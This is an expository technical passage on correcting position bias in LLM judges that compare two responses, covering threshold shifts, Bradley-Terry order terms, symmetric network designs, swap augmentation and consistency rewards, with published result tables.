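An early experiment found little difference between judging each pair once and judging it in both orders. In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) had FlanT5-3B, a small open model, rank 16 summaries of each article by coherence. For the same number of calls, judging in both orders covered half as many pairs, but the two designs' rank correlations with human scores differed by only about one point out of 100. This judge's position bias was fairly mild, so the result may not hold for a strongly biased judge.

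Randomizing the order in which responses are shown still leaves each individual verdict biased. If a judge picks a different winner on 30% of pairs when the order is swapped, the random order determines 30% of the training labels.

### Subtracting a constant

If a judge favoured the first slot by the same amount b on every pair, a developer could estimate b once, then judge each later pair in only one order and subtract b from the margin.

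In 2023, Liusie and colleagues removed position bias without judging every pair in both orders by changing the probability above which the judge picks the first response. This threshold is normally 0.5, but they moved it until each slot won half of the comparisons, which needs no human labels. A threshold of 0.3, for example, corresponds to a position bias b of −0.85 in log-odds, so the correction adds 0.85 to the log-odds of the first response.

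For pairs of news summaries from SummEval, the table shows how often the judges picked the summary in the first slot and how often they picked the one people had scored higher (their accuracy). The ranges cover four criteria and two prompts, and the accuracies are averages over the four criteria.

| Judge | First slot wins | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
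| FlanT5-3B | 37–47% | 71.5% | 72.1% |
| FlanT5-11B | 13–26% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17–68% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 18–37% | 66.1% | 69.6% |

FlanT5-11B and Llama-2-13B, which leaned most towards the second slot on average, gained the most. The constant depends on the prompt as well as the judge. On coherence, Llama-2-7B picked the first slot 41% of the time with one prompt and 68% with another that differed only slightly in wording, so a constant estimated on one prompt would have made the bias worse on the other.

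The threshold method also works only if display order is unrelated to quality. On a benchmark such as CALM, where the better response always comes first, a perfect judge would pick the first slot every time. A threshold set so that each slot wins half the time would turn half of those correct verdicts into errors.

Subtracting a judge's average slot bias leaves the variation between pairs, even if the average is estimated perfectly. It reduces the mean of s² to the variance of s. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose average was −0.33, this would remove only 0.11 of about 1.2. For Nemotron, it would remove 0.79 of about 2.1. The correction also increases the bias on some pairs. If DeepSeek favoured the first slot by 0.5 on one pair, subtracting −0.33 would raise that to 0.83. A judge whose preferences for the two slots cancel on average would get no correction.

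*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) reports a similar gap in models that reorder whole lists of recommendations. Equalizing the exposure each position gave didn't necessarily stabilize the models' preferences between two items.

### Adding an order term to the Bradley-Terry model

A statistical model can estimate the slot bias and the scores together, which also works when some chatbots appear first more often than others. Davidson and Beaver published such an extension of the Bradley-Terry model in 1977. In their version, appearing first multiplies a response's odds of winning by a constant. *DIAL* gives every judge its own constant and its own scores, and writes the model in log-odds:

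log-odds(x beats y) = r(x) − r(y) + b when x comes first

log-odds(x beats y) = r(x) − r(y) − b when y comes first.

If the data include both orders of some pairs, half the difference between the two lines gives b. But fitting the model can often recover b without any swapped pairs, because the scores of several responses constrain one another. Suppose x, y and z have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the judge's b is 0.5, and each pair appears in only one order.

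| First | Second | Log-odds for the first response |
|---|---|---|
| x | y | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| y | z | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| z | x | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 |

Adding the three log-odds cancels the scores, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves 3b = 1.5, so b is 0.5.

*DIAL* proves the general condition, which is that the comparisons connect all the responses and contain at least one loop with a non-zero order count. The count is the number of steps round the loop that leave the response shown first in that comparison, minus the number that leave the response shown second. The loop above has a count of 3. If x had appeared before z instead, the count would be 1, which is still enough. Any loop of three works, because three steps can't split evenly between the two kinds. A pair judged in both orders is a loop of two with a count of 2.

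The condition fails when a leaderboard compares every chatbot only with one baseline and always shows the baseline second. There are no loops, so raising b by 1 and lowering every chatbot's score by 1 leaves all the predictions unchanged. This shift doesn't affect the chatbots' ranking, but nobody can tell from these verdicts whether a chatbot beats the baseline. The tournaments of Gondara and colleagues used a fixed listing order but contained loops of three wherever a prompt had at least three responses, so a model with an order term could in principle have corrected them for a constant bias without more calls to the judge.

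Estimating b from loops assumes that preferences are differences of scores, and the estimate can be wrong when they aren't. In the invented table that introduced the split, the margins are 3 for x before y, 1 for y before z and 5 for x before z, so the loop gives b = 3 + 1 − 5 = −1, a preference for the second slot. The true slot preferences on these pairs are 2, −1 and 1, which average +0.67. The estimate has the wrong sign because the preferences for x over y and y over z don't sum to the preference for x over z, and because the slot preferences differ from pair to pair. Such errors may average out over many loops. Swapped pairs avoid the problem because their margins sum to 2s whatever the judge's preferences between the responses are.

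The condition also doesn't guarantee a finite estimate. If a judge picks the first slot every time, a larger b always fits the data better.

### How well do order terms work in practice?

To test the model, the *DIAL* researchers collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, 18 open models and three commercial ones. The judges compared pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM in both orders. All three datasets include human verdicts. The full method uses a small number of these to adjust the judges' combined scores towards human preferences, and the researchers measured how well the adjusted scores predicted held-out human verdicts.

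The hardest tests used the five judges whose verdicts on Chatbot Arena changed most often when the responses were swapped, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-Small 3.2. The tests included every verdict from one standard order but only 5% of those from the swapped order, so some chatbots nearly always appeared first. They also included eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time regardless of its content.

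A plain Bradley-Terry model that pooled all the verdicts predicted human choices much worse when the display was one-sided, and worse still with the artificial judges. Those judges also hurt a version of *DIAL* without the order term. The full version remained stable on all three datasets. On Chatbot Arena, it stayed stable even as the researchers reduced the share of swapped verdicts to zero. This fits the theory, since comparisons among 20 chatbots contain many loops.

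The model uses one constant for each judge's slot bias, so the researchers simulated judges whose bias varied between pairs of chatbots. The table shows how well the estimated ranking matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The constant part of the bias was mostly between 0.3 and 1.2 in size.

| Spread of slot bias between pairs | Rank agreement with the truth | Typical error in b |
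|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.928 | 0.114 |

Using only the 800 simulated human labels gave an agreement of 0.894, so the judges' verdicts remained useful. But the simulated variation was random and unrelated to the chatbots' quality. If a judge rewarded length more in the first slot than in the second, the slot effect would depend on how long each chatbot's answers were, and a constant could not correct for it.

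Liu and colleagues found that adding an order term also improved prediction. Across four datasets, it lowered log loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what happened) by 14–23% on held-out verdicts. On MT-Bench, it changed the top-ranked model from claude-v1 to GPT-4, which human voters also ranked first.

An order term can't recover a preference that a judge doesn't express. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs, and its estimated sensitivity to quality was zero even after the researchers accounted for position. For a single new pair, a statistical model with an order term can only subtract the judge's constant position bias, which is equivalent to moving the decision threshold. The order term is more useful for ranking chatbots from many verdicts.

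### Judges without a slot preference by construction

Changing the judge itself could remove s from every pair. One way is to take any function g of two responses and use

f(x, y) = g(x, y) − g(y, x)

as the margin. Swapping x and y reverses the sign, so s is exactly zero. This doesn't restrict which preferences the judge can have, because any antisymmetric f has this form with g = f/2.

Rigutini, Papini and colleagues (2023), in *SortNet*, built this symmetry into a small neural network that compares search results. The network reads a list of numbers describing each document and has two outputs, one for each document being better. Each hidden unit is paired with another that has the weights for the two documents exchanged, so swapping the documents swaps the outputs, and the difference between the outputs is g(x, y) − g(y, x). They proved that such a network can approximate practically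 any comparison with this symmetry, but it can still prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Such cycles can make the result of a sort depend on the starting order. In their tests, sorting shuffled copies of the same list mostly gave the same order, and otherwise moved only one to five items in a thousand.

A language model reads its prompt in sequence, so this trick with twin units doesn't carry over directly. The simplest way to compute g(x, y) − g(y, x) is to run the model once in each order and subtract. This is the same as swap averaging, apart from a factor of two, so it saves no calls. Its benefit comes in training, which can adjust g for the combined verdict instead of for each order separately.

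In *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited* (2019), Köppel, Segner and colleagues used a narrower design that does save calls. The same network processes each document separately, and the final step uses only the difference between the two results. They proved that the resulting preferences are antisymmetric and never form a cycle, because the method is equivalent to comparing one score per document. Reward models and judges that rate each response on its own have the same structure.

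Rating each response separately takes far fewer calls when there are many responses to compare. Ten responses need 10 calls, compared with 45 to judge every pair in one order and 90 to judge every pair in both. However, the judge never sees the responses side by side, which was a serious disadvantage for small models in 2023. When FlanT5-3B judged the coherence of summaries, its rank correlation with human scores was 14.5 out of 100 when it rated them separately and 51.2 when it compared them. Separate ratings can also work better than comparisons, as they did for Nemotron, which chose better training data from separate ratings than from a tournament.

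### Training on swapped copies

Developers can also train a pairwise judge to ignore the slots. JudgeLM, a family of judges from 2023, used *swap augmentation*, in which the training data include pairs with the responses exchanged and the label changed to match. If every pair appears in both orders, the slot doesn't predict which response is better, so the judge can't reduce its training error by favouring one slot.

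When a judge is trained on both copies to match a true preference, its loss includes the mean of s², by the squared-error theorem. Training therefore penalises all slot preferences, including those that vary between pairs. (Most judges learn to predict a letter, which involves a different loss formula but has a similar effect.) The penalty applies only to the training pairs, so s may be nonzero on new ones.

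### Rewarding consistent verdicts

Reinforcement learning can reward the two verdicts jointly. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs, 17,000 from chatbot prompts and 5,000 from mathematics problems. They made the worse response by having a model answer a distorted version of the prompt, or by picking a wrong solution, so the correct verdict was known. The judge reasoned about each pair in both orders and earned a consistency reward only if both verdicts were correct.

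*R³-SQL* (2026) adapts the idea to a model that ranks candidate database queries. It gives 1 point for a correct choice and another 0.5 if the choice stays correct after the candidates swap positions. The table compares the average reward per verdict under these schemes and two simpler ones.

| Verdicts on a pair | Correctness only | Both must be correct (*J1*) | Correctness plus bonus (*R³-SQL*) | Agreement only |
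|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Same slot in both orders | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong in both orders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding agreement alone would be a mistake, as the last column shows, because a judge that always preferred the longer response would get the maximum reward on every pair.

Requiring both verdicts to be correct avoids this but may replace position bias with a bias that swapping the order can't detect. Suppose the judge can't tell which response is better. Under the correctness reward, always picking the first slot earns 0.5 on average, and so does always picking the longer response if it is better half the time. Under the joint reward, always picking the first slot earns nothing, while always picking the longer response still earns 0.5. The joint reward therefore encourages the judge to settle close calls by some feature of the responses,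 whether or not that feature is related to quality.

### Consistency and accuracy after training

The usual score for trained judges is the share of pairs on which they are right in both orders, and this score mixes consistency with accuracy. A flipped pair adds half a point to average accuracy but nothing to this score, so without ties

share right in both orders = average accuracy − F/2.

A judge can raise the score by changing its verdict less often when the order is swapped, or by being right more often. Random guessing scores 25%, and always picking the same slot scores zero.

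*FormalRewardBench* (2026), which asks judges to tell correct formal proofs from incorrect ones, reports enough figures to separate position bias from poor judgment. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a proof-writing model, was right on 94.9% of pairs when the correct proof came first, on 9.8% when it came second, and on 9.4% in both orders. It must therefore have picked whichever proof came first in both orders on 85.5% of pairs, and its average accuracy was 52%, about the same as guessing. When it rated each proof separately, which rules out position bias, it still scored only 13.7%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.4% of pairs, but its accuracy was zero because it consistently chose the wrong proof.

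The main results for *J1* use one measure or the other, depending on the benchmark. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge trained on the same data by a different method.

| Judge | RewardBench: accuracy in one random order | JudgeBench: right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 69.5% | 32.3% |
| EvalPlanner, 8B | 83.0% | 30.2% |
| J1, 8B | 85.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, before training | 85.4% | 48.6% |
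| EvalPlanner, 70B | 93.8% | 56.6% |
| J1, 70B | 93.3% | 60.0% |

The small EvalPlanner was far more accurate than its base model on RewardBench, but it was right in both orders no more often on JudgeBench. The small J1 improved on both measures. A consistency reward should produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because the benchmarks contain different pairs and the training methods differ in other ways. For the large models, the 3.4-point gap on JudgeBench is about 12 of 350 pairs.

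Later work has the same difficulty. *ConsistRM* (2026) has a judge generate its own training labels and favours those its repeated attempts agree on. The judge's score for handling both orders rose by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary fine-tuning, but part of that gain could come from higher accuracy rather than less position bias.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, also trained for consistency between a judge's separate ratings and its pairwise verdicts. If the two always agreed, the verdicts would be as free of position bias as the ratings. They report better agreement with reference labels and smaller effects from some irrelevant features, which they take to include position, length and format. Training against several biases at once makes it harder for a judge to replace one with another.

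A developer who wants to use a trained judge with one call per pair still has to test it in both orders on a sample of the pairs it will judge. If swapping the order flips the verdict on none of 300 such pairs, the flip rate on similar pairs is probably no higher than 1%.
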